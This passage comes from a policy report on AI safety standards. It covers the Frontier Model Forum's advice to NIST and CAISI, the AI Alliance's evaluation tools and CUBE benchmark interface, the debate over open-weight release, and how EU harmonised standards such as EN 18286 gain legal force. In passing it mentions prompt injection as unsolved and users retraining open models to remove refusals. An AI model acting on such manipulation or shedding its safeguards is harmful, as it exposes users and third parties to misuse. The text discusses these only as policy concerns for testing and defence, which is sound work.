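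Then comes the pass mark. Suppose the committee sets it at 15 points, so that a model with less uplift needs no extra safeguards. With 100 people in each group, the trial above gives an estimate of 10 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20:

10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) × 100 ≈ 10 ± 9.8 percentage points

The model passes if only the estimate counts, and fails if the whole interval has to lie below 15. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin shrinks to about 4.9 points, and the model passes under both rules, though only just under the interval rule. If the standard did not say which rule applies, a company would have a reason to run small trials, because they could easily miss a large effect.

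Whether 15 points is the right number depends on how much harm a society will accept in exchange for a model's benefits, so no statistical method can determine it. The Forum writes that such decisions need public debate and a wide range of views. Its members can explain what a given uplift would mean in practice, but they have an interest in a generous limit.

Finally, the assessor needs the plan written before the trial, the exact model version, an account of how participants were chosen, every result including failed runs, and a way to repeat at least part of the test. The Forum treats a plan written in advance as optional and sometimes undesirable, because researchers often discover flaws in their design only during testing. A standard could deal with that by allowing changes to the plan as long as the developer records and explains them. In its report on outside assessors, the Forum also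 says that the near-identical model and complete documentation needed for a repeat test are often hard to get.

With these additions, and with numbers invented for the example, the requirement becomes:

> Before release, the developer shall conduct a randomised trial under the procedure in Annex A, with at least 400 participants in each group. The developer shall apply the safeguards in Annex B unless the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for uplift is below 15 percentage points. The developer shall give the assessor the original plan, any changes to it, the model version and all results.

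Two assessors could now reach the same verdict. But the developer would need at least 800 participants per model to test for just one of several dangers, and the Forum already doubts that such trials are feasible for every release. The committee could instead require an inexpensive benchmark comparison, and a full trial only if the new model scores higher than an approved older one. This requirement would be much easier to check, but the assessor would learn less about the actual danger.

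The committee could also specify no numbers and instead require each developer to set and justify a threshold, test against it and keep records. Quality management standards such as ISO 9001 work roughly this way. The Forum's members could probably meet such a requirement quite soon, since they already publish frameworks. An assessor could check whether a company had followed its own rules, but a company with a lax threshold would pass as easily as one with a strict threshold. The certificate would therefore be little evidence of how dangerous the model is.

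### Advice to American standard-setters

The Forum's comments to American bodies show how it would like its methods to enter formal standards. The first, *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024), welcomed draft government guidance on the misuse of powerful models. A year later, the Forum commented on a text meant to lead to a standard.

NIST was preparing a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). A zero draft is a preliminary text that NIST writes with public input and then offers to a standards organisation as a starting point. NIST (2025) described the planned document as an overarching framework that would fit with present and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing, and asked for comments by 12 September. NIST's *Outline* put specific testing methods in an appendix because they were so diverse and some were immature.

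The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs separate guidance. It compares a general-purpose model with a system that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The X-ray system takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so its designers know what to test. A general-purpose model accepts almost any question, and its makers cannot list everything it might be able to do. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to a European standard.

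The Forum therefore asked for a separate appendix based on "these and similar emerging practices", by which it mainly meant its own technical reports. This was a proper request, since NIST had invited suggestions of specific documents. The Forum also wanted NIST to submit the draft to SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee that writes international AI standards. This could bring some of the Forum members' methods into a formal international standard.

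The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of a finished product, because a product may add safeguards or create new risks. It wanted tests of biological dangers to involve life scientists with advanced degrees and hands-on laboratory experience, which is more specific than most of its reports. It also asked NIST to separate developers' internal tests from tests for conformity assessment, and to follow the guidance of CASCO, ISO's committee on the subject. This last request is especially useful because a conformity test must give the same result whoever runs it, while an internal test only has to inform the developer's next decision.

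The advice on marginal risk is harder to defend. The Forum recommended that the standard "elaborate on marginal risk approaches" and explained how they help to show what a model adds to existing dangers. It did not mention the main objection, risk creep, although it had described the problem in its own report less than three months earlier. NIST would have learned about it only by following the footnotes. The same report had also treated the choice of baseline as open, but a standard that adopted marginal risk would go some way towards settling that question in favour of the approach most members already used.

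In March 2026 the Forum answered a request from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, for information about the security of AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) names four concerns: harmful or unintended actions, leaks of sensitive data, tampering with a model during training, and careless configuration. It describes prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads manipulates what it does, as currently unsolved. Although its members build some of the most widely used agents in the world, the Forum asked CAISI, a government body, to develop rigorous evaluation frameworks. It said that progress would require repeatable ways to measure both reliability and resistance to prompt injection.

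### What members do, and what follows if they don't

The Forum derived most of these practices from what its members were already doing, so the members probably follow them to some extent. But the reports do not show how widely each practice is used. *Third-Party Assessments*, for example, covers approaches "used or considered" by various members, and a member may have considered an approach without using it.

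*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies, six of them Forum members. In its original August 2024 study, METR found that every policy it examined used capability thresholds and committed the company to testing whether its models were approaching them. This matches the core of what the Forum recommended to NIST. METR is not a complete outsider, since it published an early primer on such policies, but anyone can check its findings against the policies themselves.

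Support for outside assessment is weaker. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo that compares company frameworks with international risk management standards, finds that the frameworks include concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and evaluation triggers. But it finds incident reporting channels and external assessments only "in some cases", even though external assessments would best allow outsiders to check the companies.

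Both studies compare documents, but a company can publish a good policy and neglect it, and outsiders know much less about what companies do internally. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) noted that the implementation and use of the Forum's information-sharing agreement were unclear. The Forum has since reported some results, but without figures.

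With some exceptions, it is hard to check whether a company has followed the Forum's reports. An assessor with access to the company could establish whether separate teams build and test its models, whether it measured the recall of a detection system, or whether it commissioned an outside review. These checks would not show whether the tests were hard enough or the remaining risk acceptable. The Forum cannot be blamed for the immature science, and inventing exact limits and presenting them as established would have been worse. But its members could agree to run two or three of the same cyber benchmarks with the same tools and publish the results side by side, which would require no new science and no agreement on a pass mark.

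The reports create neither a presumption of conformity nor any duty, even where they overlap with the EU's Code of Practice. By contrast, SB 53, a Californian law of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their own framework and comply with it, and the state can seek civil penalties if they don't. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name the Forum, but the Forum's reports are an obvious candidate for the last category. A Californian developer may therefore have to explain publicly what it does with such advice, though it is probably free to choose something else and explain why.

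## The AI Alliance: open development and standards by adoption

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023, a little over four months after the Forum, with a much broader group of 57 founding organisations. Eighteen were universities, such as Cornell, ETH Zurich and the University of Tokyo, and others were research bodies such as CERN and NASA. The companies included the chip makers AMD and Intel, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. The Forum's four founders, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, were not among them, and Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that Amazon and Nvidia were also missing.

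The companies disagreed about how to release models. In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Meta released its Llama models this way, while the Forum's founders kept their strongest models on their own servers. *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) described an industry split into camps over the question. The split was never complete, since Meta also joined the Forum five months later.

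### Aims and policy

At its launch, the Alliance planned to develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety tools. It also wanted to advance open models, improve the software that lets AI run on different makers' chips, teach AI skills, inform policymakers and encourage open development. The work on chip software suits AMD and Intel, which compete with Nvidia.

Advocacy has since become more prominent. On its membership page for companies, the AI Alliance warns that "regulation could significantly block open source AI models" and calls the other side "well-organized and well-funded". It plans a publicity campaign, briefings for Congress, and a modern equivalent of the "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce", the 1997 paper in which the Clinton administration called for the private sector to lead on the early internet. The AI Alliance also urged New York's lawmakers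 to rethink the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models. The fear of restrictions has some basis, since Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

The two founders have not always agreed on regulation. IBM signed the EU's Code of Practice, but Meta refused to. The Alliance's lead for Europe, based at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, deals with EU policy and standards bodies.

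### Members, governance and money

By July 2026 the Alliance had 205 member organisations in 29 countries, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. It had incorporated a year earlier as two non-profits. The Alliance describes one as a charity that coordinates research and publishes software, data and models, and the other as a trade association for lobbying and for "establishing commercial practices or standards". In 2025 the Alliance called the charity a registered 501(c)(3) organisation, but in a November 2026 notice in its *Blogs* section it said that the American tax authority had yet to approve that status.

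Each non-profit has a board, which handles money and legal matters. A steering committee advises on strategy, and project leaders make the daily technical decisions. Some projects belong to the Alliance, while others remain under a member's control, with or without the Alliance's support. All projects must disclose who leads them, how they make decisions, and where their code, data and funding come from. They must also publish their results under licences that allow reuse.

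Joining the AI Alliance's charity is free, although the Alliance expects members to contribute resources. The trade association charges fees at four levels, but the Alliance does not list the prices. Each member at the highest level gets a seat on the policy steering committee, and each member at the next level gets a vote for that committee. For 2026, the Alliance set a fundraising target of more than $100 million, over thirty times the Forum's revenue in fiscal year 2025, plus 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing. It does not list what it has raised alongside these targets.

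Meta's role has shrunk, and IBM is clearly the leading company. When the two non-profits were set up in June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that a representative of Meta would co-chair both boards with IBM's Anthony Annunziata. A year later, nobody from Meta was on either board. The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page of August 2026 lists Annunziata as sole chairman of the charity and as the only director of the association, though the association's list may be incomplete, because it included two others in June. Yann LeCun, the Alliance's chief science advisor, has left Meta to run a start-up. Meta is still listed as a member, so it has probably stayed in the Alliance without helping to run it.

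### The safety and evaluation projects

In October 2024, an AI Alliance working group's *Trust and Safety Evaluations* (2024) listed four things that developers lacked: a taxonomy of tests beyond the existing lists of risks, software to run the tests, leaderboards that users could adapt, and a recommended set of tools. The Alliance has made visible progress on the taxonomy and the tools.

The taxonomy sorts well over a hundred benchmarks by the skill they measure, such as reading comprehension, reasoning or programming. The AI Alliance calls it a "very rough and incomplete draft", and it contains serious mistakes. It lists WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, as a reading comprehension test for "document processing", where a developer looking for tests of dangerous knowledge would not expect to find it. It also describes GPQA, a set of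 graduate-level science questions, as "general public question answering".

The recommended tools are more useful. In the AI Alliance's *The Evaluation Reference Stack*, the Alliance aims for a "de-facto standard" platform for running tests, made from tools that people already use:

- LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, puts a model through established benchmarks and calculates the scores.
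- Unitxt, from IBM, lets developers write down a test as a recipe that specifies the dataset and the exact wording of the prompt. Small changes in wording can change a score, so two laboratories need the same recipe to get comparable results.
- EvalAssist, also from IBM, helps people write the criteria by which one model judges another model's answers.
- Phoenix, from the company Arize, records the steps an application takes, so that developers can find out where it went wrong.

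The Alliance was still preparing instructions for running the reference stack's components together, according to its *Deployment of the Reference Stack Components*. Few outsiders seem to have noticed the project. In December 2025, Good First Issue's *The-AI-Alliance/trust-safety-evals* listed 12 stars (bookmarks by other programmers) and 38 open issues for the project's code repository.

More recently, the working group has focused on helping ordinary software developers. A chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so developers can't test it against one right answer as they can a conventional program, which gives the same output for the same input. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* page therefore proposes "unit benchmarks", small sets of questions about a single behaviour. For example, a bank could ask its chatbot about a stolen card in 200 different ways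 and require it to block the card at least 198 times.

The Alliance also publishes a beginners' guide to trust and safety. For hazard tests, the guide refers readers to AILuminate, a benchmark by MLCommons. MLCommons specialises in measuring AI and is a founding member of the Alliance.

The AI Alliance's *Our Work* still listed all of these projects in November 2026, but that does not show that anyone was maintaining them. The Alliance's five latest blog posts at the time were about its own future or "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or organisation controls itself.

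The AI Alliance's main project on sovereign AI is Tapestry, in which institutions train a shared model without handing over their data. Each site trains a copy on its own data and sends only the updated weights to the others, which merge them. The Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports the partners' first trial, completed in September 2026 across India, Australia and the United States. With the same total amount of training, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. Training a model further on material from a particular culture changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The partners deserve credit for reporting this second result, which is a useful warning for anyone who wants to certify a model's values with a questionnaire.

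Tapestry's partners hope to start training a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 if they can find the money, data and computing power. No single authority controls the training, so the partners would also have to agree on who tests the finished model and who is responsible for it under laws such as the AI Act.

### CUBE, a common interface for benchmarks

The Alliance project that most resembles a technical standard is CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments), which deals with benchmarks for AI agents. These benchmarks need a working environment as well as a list of questions. WebArena, for instance, gives the agent a set of private websites, including a forum and a code-hosting site. OSWorld gives it a complete desktop computer and needs more than 20 gigabytes of memory per agent.

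Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, count over 300 such benchmarks and several competing platforms for running them, each with its own interface. Making 300 benchmarks work on five platforms could take 300 × 5 = 1,500 separate connections. If every benchmark and every platform supported the same interface, 300 + 5 = 305 adaptations would be enough. The interface has four layers:

- Task: the agent asks which actions are available, chooses one and observes the result. The platform can reset the task and ask for the score.
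- Benchmark: the platform lists the tasks, starts a fresh copy of one, and shuts it down afterwards. It can pass on a number called a seed, which reproduces the same random starting conditions.
- Package: the benchmark's author declares what it needs, such as a virtual machine, and the platform supplies it on a laptop, a cluster or a cloud service.
- Registry: a shared catalogue lets researchers search for benchmarks, for example by the computing power they require.

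Each package must also include a few sample tasks with known correct behaviour and a scripted agent to run them. If the scripted agent fails, the researcher knows something is wrong with the installation before attributing a failure to a model.

The Forum's members use different tools in their cyber tests, and CUBE could make those tests easier to compare. A benchmark in CUBE format comes with default tools, so two companies could easily run the same test under the same conditions. But CUBE lets researchers replace the tools, because some want to study how different tools affect the results. Companies would still have to agree to use the defaults, or at least to report what they changed.

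The AI Alliance's *Common Unified Benchmark Environments* describes the project as an alpha version, warns that the interfaces may change and invites early adopters.

### Has the Alliance produced a standard by adoption?

A standard by adoption is a tool or format that becomes a common reference because many people use it, without needing a committee's approval. Each new user gives others a reason to support it too, until using anything else becomes inconvenient. CUBE builds on two examples. Gym, which OpenAI released in 2016, gave researchers a common way to connect a learning program to a practice environment. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects models to outside tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both helped found the Forum, but neither was among the Alliance's founders.

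LM Evaluation Harness also qualifies as a standard by adoption. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval* page, researchers have used it in hundreds of papers, and dozens of organisations, including Nvidia, use it internally. But EleutherAI made it, and it was already popular when the Alliance recommended it. Unitxt has a weaker claim to being a standard. Stanford CRFM's *Advancing Customizable Benchmarking in HELM via Unitxt Integration* (2024) announced that users of HELM, Stanford's well-known evaluation software, could run Unitxt tests. This is good evidence that people outside IBM found Unitxt useful, but IBM deserves more of the credit than the Alliance.

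There is little evidence that people use the Alliance's own products. In May 2026, the only project pinned on its GitHub page, a program for asking questions about a website, had 80 stars. Stars are a poor measure of use, but a widely used tool would normally have thousands. The Alliance's catalogue of open datasets with a clear licence and origin contained 38 items and was still labelled a work in progress.

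CUBE has the best prospects, but it has competitors. Lacoste and colleagues mention a Berkeley group's rival proposal for a common interface, and OpenEnv, a platform from Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face that has its own interface. Meta and Hugging Face are founding members of the Alliance, so even the Alliance's members have not settled on CUBE.

The same is true of how people report scores. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a project led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, which has converted more than 22,000 model results from 31 formats into one. With so many formats, the field is far from having a common one. The new format may well succeed, but IBM presents it as a community project, not the Alliance's.

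The Alliance has therefore not yet produced a standard by adoption. Its members have made some promising tools, and the Alliance may help those tools spread.

### The four tests applied to the Alliance

The Alliance is much more open to participation than the Forum. Anyone can read the code of its projects, report a problem or propose a change without joining or paying. But companies can buy influence over its policy positions through the higher membership fees.

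The Alliance's adoption procedure is weaker. The boards or their delegates approve new projects, but the governance rules do not provide for a public consultation or a vote on a finished specification. Decisions in the Alliance's own projects are supposed to be "community-driven", which in practice probably means the project leaders listen to contributors and then decide. Critics can at least see the discussion, and the licence lets them copy the whole specification and develop their own version, which they could not do with a European standard. If many did so, however, there would no longer be one standard.

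Outsiders can check compliance with CUBE fairly easily by running the software and seeing whether it works. This only tests compatibility, and a benchmark can follow CUBE perfectly and still be a bad measure of danger. The taxonomy and the beginners' guide contain nothing precise enough to comply with.

Following an Alliance specification has no legal effect. A benchmark that does not follow CUBE will not run on platforms that support only CUBE, but this will matter little unless many platforms adopt it. Wide use could eventually have some legal value, because market acceptance is one of the conditions an outside specification must meet to gain the EU's limited recognition for use in public tenders.

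### The Alliance and the Forum compared

| | Frontier Model Forum | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six companies that build or deploy frontier models | More than 200 companies, universities and other organisations |
| Work in progress | Mostly private | Mostly public |
| Confidential information | Members exchange it under an agreement | Participants may not bring it into any project |
| Main concerns | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI acting without human direction | Unreliable or offensive output, dependence on a few companies |
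| Main output | Reports on members' practices | Software, data, models and guides |
| Lobbying | Has a policy against it | Lobbies openly for open models |

The Forum and the Alliance differ most clearly in their rules on confidential information. The Forum's members can warn one another about a working jailbreak that nobody should publish. The Alliance forbids such exchanges, partly to stay within competition law, so its projects can use only what is safe to publish, but outsiders can check its work.

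The two bodies also classify tests differently. The Frontier Model Forum sorts safety evaluations for biology by method and by subject, while the Alliance's taxonomy starts from general skills and has no category for weapons. The Alliance's *Trusted Evals request for proposals* did seek better tests for cyber security and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, among other fields. But most Alliance members use or study AI without building frontier models, and they are more likely to worry about a chatbot that invents facts.

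A standards committee could use the Forum's greater knowledge of which dangers to test for and the Alliance's greater experience of writing test software that outsiders can run.

### Does open release make AI safer?

The Alliance argues that openness helps safety as well as competition. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said at the launch that with open development more people could "work on safety". The argument is a good one, because researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings, retrain it to see whether its safeguards still work, and publish the results without asking the developer. They can also keep the exact version they tested, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later. If the model is closed, the company may change or withdraw that version before then. The Forum itself lists the difficulty of obtaining a near-identical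 model as an obstacle to repeating tests.

However, Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. With open weights, researchers can study what such a model does, but without this information they often cannot trace its behavior back to the training data.

The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights. If a closed model turns out to help people make weapons, the company can add a filter, block those users or switch the model off. Copies of an open model stay on other people's computers, where the developer cannot monitor their use or force an update. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing harmful requests. Open release therefore largely removes two of the Forum's five families of safeguards, monitoring and access control, and makes a third, training the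 model to refuse, much less reliable.

Supporters of open release can reply that being able to recall a model matters only if the model adds much to what people can already get. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so one developer's decision to withhold its weights may not delay access to a dangerous ability for long. Withholding the weights also prevents defenders from studying the model and running it on their own systems.

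This reply is convincing for a model no more dangerous than those already available for download, but much weaker for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold. A closed model with the same ability may already exist, but its developer can still monitor it, so the open release adds a new danger. The reply is also a version of the marginal risk argument, so it shares that argument's weakness, risk creep. Even four months is enough time to repair some software flaws or to let outside researchers test the weights under secure conditions before everyone gets them.

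A safety standard would therefore have to treat open models differently. The assessor should retrain the model to remove its refusals, because some users will do the same, and then measure what it can do. The model would have to pass that test before release, since the developer could not correct a mistake afterwards. None of the safety projects on the Alliance's list provides such a test, although Alliance members release many of the models that would need one.

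## How a European harmonised standard is made and what legal force it has

Neither the Forum nor the Alliance can give a text legal effect as a European standard. That requires a procedure in which the Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, develop it, and the Commission decides whether to cite the result in the Official Journal. This division of work goes back to 1985, when the EU began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and to leave the technical details to standards. The AI Act follows the same model for high-risk AI systems. For instance, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard should then explain how a company measures accuracy and what it has to record.

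### From the request to a finished draft

A standardisation request is a Commission decision that lists the legal requirements the standards must cover and sets a deadline. A committee of member states votes on the request before the Commission adopts it, and CEN and CENELEC may refuse it. The Commission adopted its first request on AI on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and replaced it in June 2025 with a version based on the final Act. According to the European Commission, the work covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The list does not include general-purpose models.

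JTC 21 then drafts the standards in working groups. Experts propose wording, raise objections and revise the text until they reach consensus, which can take a long time. In December 2025 the group on risk management was still going through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for a JTC 21 task group. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers. They explain the law and warn the experts when a draft departs from it, but they do not write the text or vote.

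When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry under a number beginning with "prEN". Each national standards body runs a consultation in its own country, where anyone can comment without being a member of that body. A national consultation may close before the European one. The enquiry on the quality management standard lasted twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The national bodies also vote at this stage on whether the draft is broadly acceptable.

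In the next stage, comment resolution, the working group decides which comments to accept and changes the draft accordingly. An outsider with a good argument has the best chance of altering the text at this stage. Comment resolution can also delay a committee by many months, so in November 2025 JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for it.

### Who votes

The final step within CEN and CENELEC is the formal vote, in which the national bodies approve or reject the finished text. They can still correct the language, but not the technical content. A standard passes if at least 55% of the bodies that vote are in favour and those bodies represent at least 65% of the population of the countries voting. Abstentions do not count.

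The population rule gives the large countries considerable power. If only the 27 EU countries vote and the German, French and Italian bodies oppose a standard, it fails. The other 24 bodies cast 89% of the votes, but their countries have only about 53% of the EU's population.

Companies have no vote, though they can try to persuade their national body's committee. Under the 2022 amendment, only national bodies can decide whether to accept a request, start the individual projects needed to fulfil it, or adopt, revise or withdraw a standard.

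The amendment changed fairly little in CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already held the votes. It mattered more in ETSI, where companies are direct members and the EU wanted to prevent undue influence from outside Europe. It may also affect some members of CEN, such as Britain's BSI. The regulation defines a national body as one that a member state has notified to the Commission, which seems to exclude BSI from these decisions even though it is still a member of CEN and CENELEC.

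### The Commission's assessment and the citation

Adoption alone does not give a standard legal effect. The Commission then checks whether the standard meets its request. For many laws, it relies on outside consultants for this check, but for the AI Act it uses its own AI Office, with help from its research centre.

The European Commission described its criteria for harmonised standards to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating a complaint about JTC 21's openness. A standard should be consistent with EU law and not reinterpret it. Its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that a company can demonstrate compliance objectively. The Forum's reports would not meet the criteria on wording and reproducible tests.

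Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. Quality management doesn't fit this criterion easily because it is about how a company organises its work, so the Commission must have applied the criterion with some flexibility there.

The Commission reviewed the standards for the AI Act while they were still drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials assessed all the drafts against the same criteria. They found problems with the level of detail of the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. Later that year the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft again and listed improvements the draft would need before it could support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. In November 2025 the Commission confirmed that it would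 assess every requested standard before the standard went to public enquiry. This should prevent a committee from spending a year on a text that the Commission then rejects, but it also gives the Commission more influence over a text that it officially does not write. The Commission's position is that it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard follows the procedure and matches the law.

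If the assessment is positive, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard by number and title in the Official Journal, but the text of the standard does not appear there. Annex Z of the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

If the assessment is negative, the Commission can ask for changes or write common specifications itself. Article 41 of the AI Act allows common specifications when, for example, the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. Complying with common specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any for AI, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

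### What the presumption of conformity covers

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a cited standard, but only to the extent that the standard covers those requirements. Conforming to a cited standard on cybersecurity, for example, creates no presumption about human oversight. The system must actually conform, so a company's announcement that it follows the standard is not enough. A company that applies only some of the clauses gets the presumption only for what those clauses cover.

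An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the system does not conform to the standard, perhaps because the company skipped a required test, or that it conforms but still falls short of the law because the standard has a gap. The AI Act allows for such gaps by requiring a national authority that restricts a system to tell the Commission and the other member states whether the problem is due to shortcomings in a harmonised standard. Under Article 82, an authority can demand corrective action even if a system complies with the Act, when it still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

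These measures affect one system at a time. A member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection to the standard itself. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. If it withdraws the citation, every company that relied on the standard loses the presumption and has to show compliance another way.

Ignoring the standard is often expensive because the company has to work out what the law requires in technical terms, document its solution and convince an authority that may be comparing the solution with the standard anyway. Customers may also ask for compliance with the standard in their contracts because they have no better way of judging a supplier.

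For some systems, such as those that recognise people's faces at a distance, the AI Act lets the company selling the system assess its own compliance only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If the standards do not exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must pay a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, to examine the system.

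### Two judgments of the Court of Justice

The EU's Court of Justice had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott Construction*. An Irish builder had used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which made it swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The contract dispute depended partly on an Irish standard that reproduced a harmonised European standard for such materials, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the European standard.

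The Court of Justice first had to decide whether it could interpret a text written by a private organisation, and in October 2016 it ruled that it could. A harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, because it implements an EU directive, the Commission requests it and monitors its development, and the citation gives it legal effects.

But the Court did not make the standard compulsory. It also decided that the presumption did not bind the Irish court in assessing whether the rock was of merchantable quality or fit for its purpose under Irish sales law. A supplier can therefore satisfy regulators and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer. The case did not settle whether a court can annul a defective standard, because nobody had asked the Court of Justice to annul one.

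The European Commission accepts that the judgment obliges it to monitor the process in detail. It has since moved its citations from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section, and it says it is constantly improving its reviews "to avoid legal challenges". The judgment has probably made the Commission more demanding, because any flawed standard it cites is now part of EU law.

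If harmonised standards are law, people should be able to read them for free, but national standards bodies sell them and depend on the income. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from objects that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

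In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision in *Public.Resource.Org*, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they are part of EU law. This was especially clear for the nickel standard, because the EU's chemicals law requires companies to use the CEN test methods and they could not show compliance another way.

The judgment concerned a request for documents. One of the Court's advocates general had argued that harmonised standards lack copyright protection, but the Court did not decide that, and it did not order the Commission to put every standard online. The Commission reads the judgment as covering only cited standards. On this reading, drafts, experts' contributions and minutes can remain confidential because they have no legal effect yet. The distinction makes legal sense, but it means that, except during the enquiry, the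 public gains a right to the text only after the last chance to change it.

The Commission's October 2026 proposal would amend the standardisation regulation to provide free access to standards. Companies and citizens would find the standards in dedicated repositories, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### EN 18286, the first standard cited for the AI Act

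EN 18286 sets requirements for a company's quality management system and supports Article 17 of the Act. That article requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have written policies and procedures for areas including design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and record-keeping. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector.

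Under a quality management system, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, decides in advance who may approve a new version, which tests it must pass, and where the results go. It also assigns people to collect complaints from employers and applicants and to notify the authorities after a serious incident. An assessor can ask for the procedure and the records of the last three releases to check whether the company followed it.

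The assessor would not learn from this whether the software ranks applicants fairly. That depends on the requirements for data and accuracy, which other standards cover. If the company conforms to EN 18286, authorities must presume that its quality management complies with Article 17, but this presumption does not extend to the ranking. CEN-CENELEC writes that the standard "changes everything", which is a strong claim for a standard that covers one article of the Act.

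The standard took nearly three and a half years from the first request to the citation:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First standardisation request | 22 May 2023 |
| Amended request | June 2025 |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote closed | 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption by CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The date of the vote comes from CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives the last two dates and lists the citation as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

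At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC was already calling EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. This was accurate in that the Commission had requested the standard, but a company that followed it in August had no presumption of conformity. The presumption began with the citation in October. It still has little practical use, because Article 17 will not apply to any provider before December 2027. Companies can use the time to set up their systems, knowing that following the standard will give them the presumption once the article applies.

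### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

CEN and CENELEC prefer to adopt international standards where they can. ISO and IEC published one on management systems for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and companies soon began to advertise their certificates. The European Commission concluded that the standard could not serve for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the overall objective of the management system.

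In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, and the effect can be good or bad. An organisation looks at what might help or hinder its objectives. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the purpose of the Act is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

In the recruitment example, suppose the software wrongly rejects a small group of disabled applicants. Few find out, hardly any complain, and the employers are satisfied. A company that assesses only threats to its own objectives could rate this risk as minor. Under the Act the risk is serious, because the applicants are harmed just as much whether or not the company loses anything.

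ISO/IEC 42001 takes such harm into account by requiring an organisation to assess the consequences of its AI systems for individuals and society. But the organisation sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept, whereas a provider under the AI Act has to meet requirements set by the legislator. The ISO management system is meant to help an organisation manage AI responsibly in general, while the one required by Article 17 is meant to ensure that each high-risk system complies with the Act.

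JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286 as a new standard. It also held a separate enquiry, from November 2025 to February 2026, on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. Adoption alone would not give ISO/IEC 42001 the presumption of conformity. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has probably done much of the organisational work for EN 18286, but it still has to meet the requirements that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover.

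### Missed deadlines and the shortcut of October 2025

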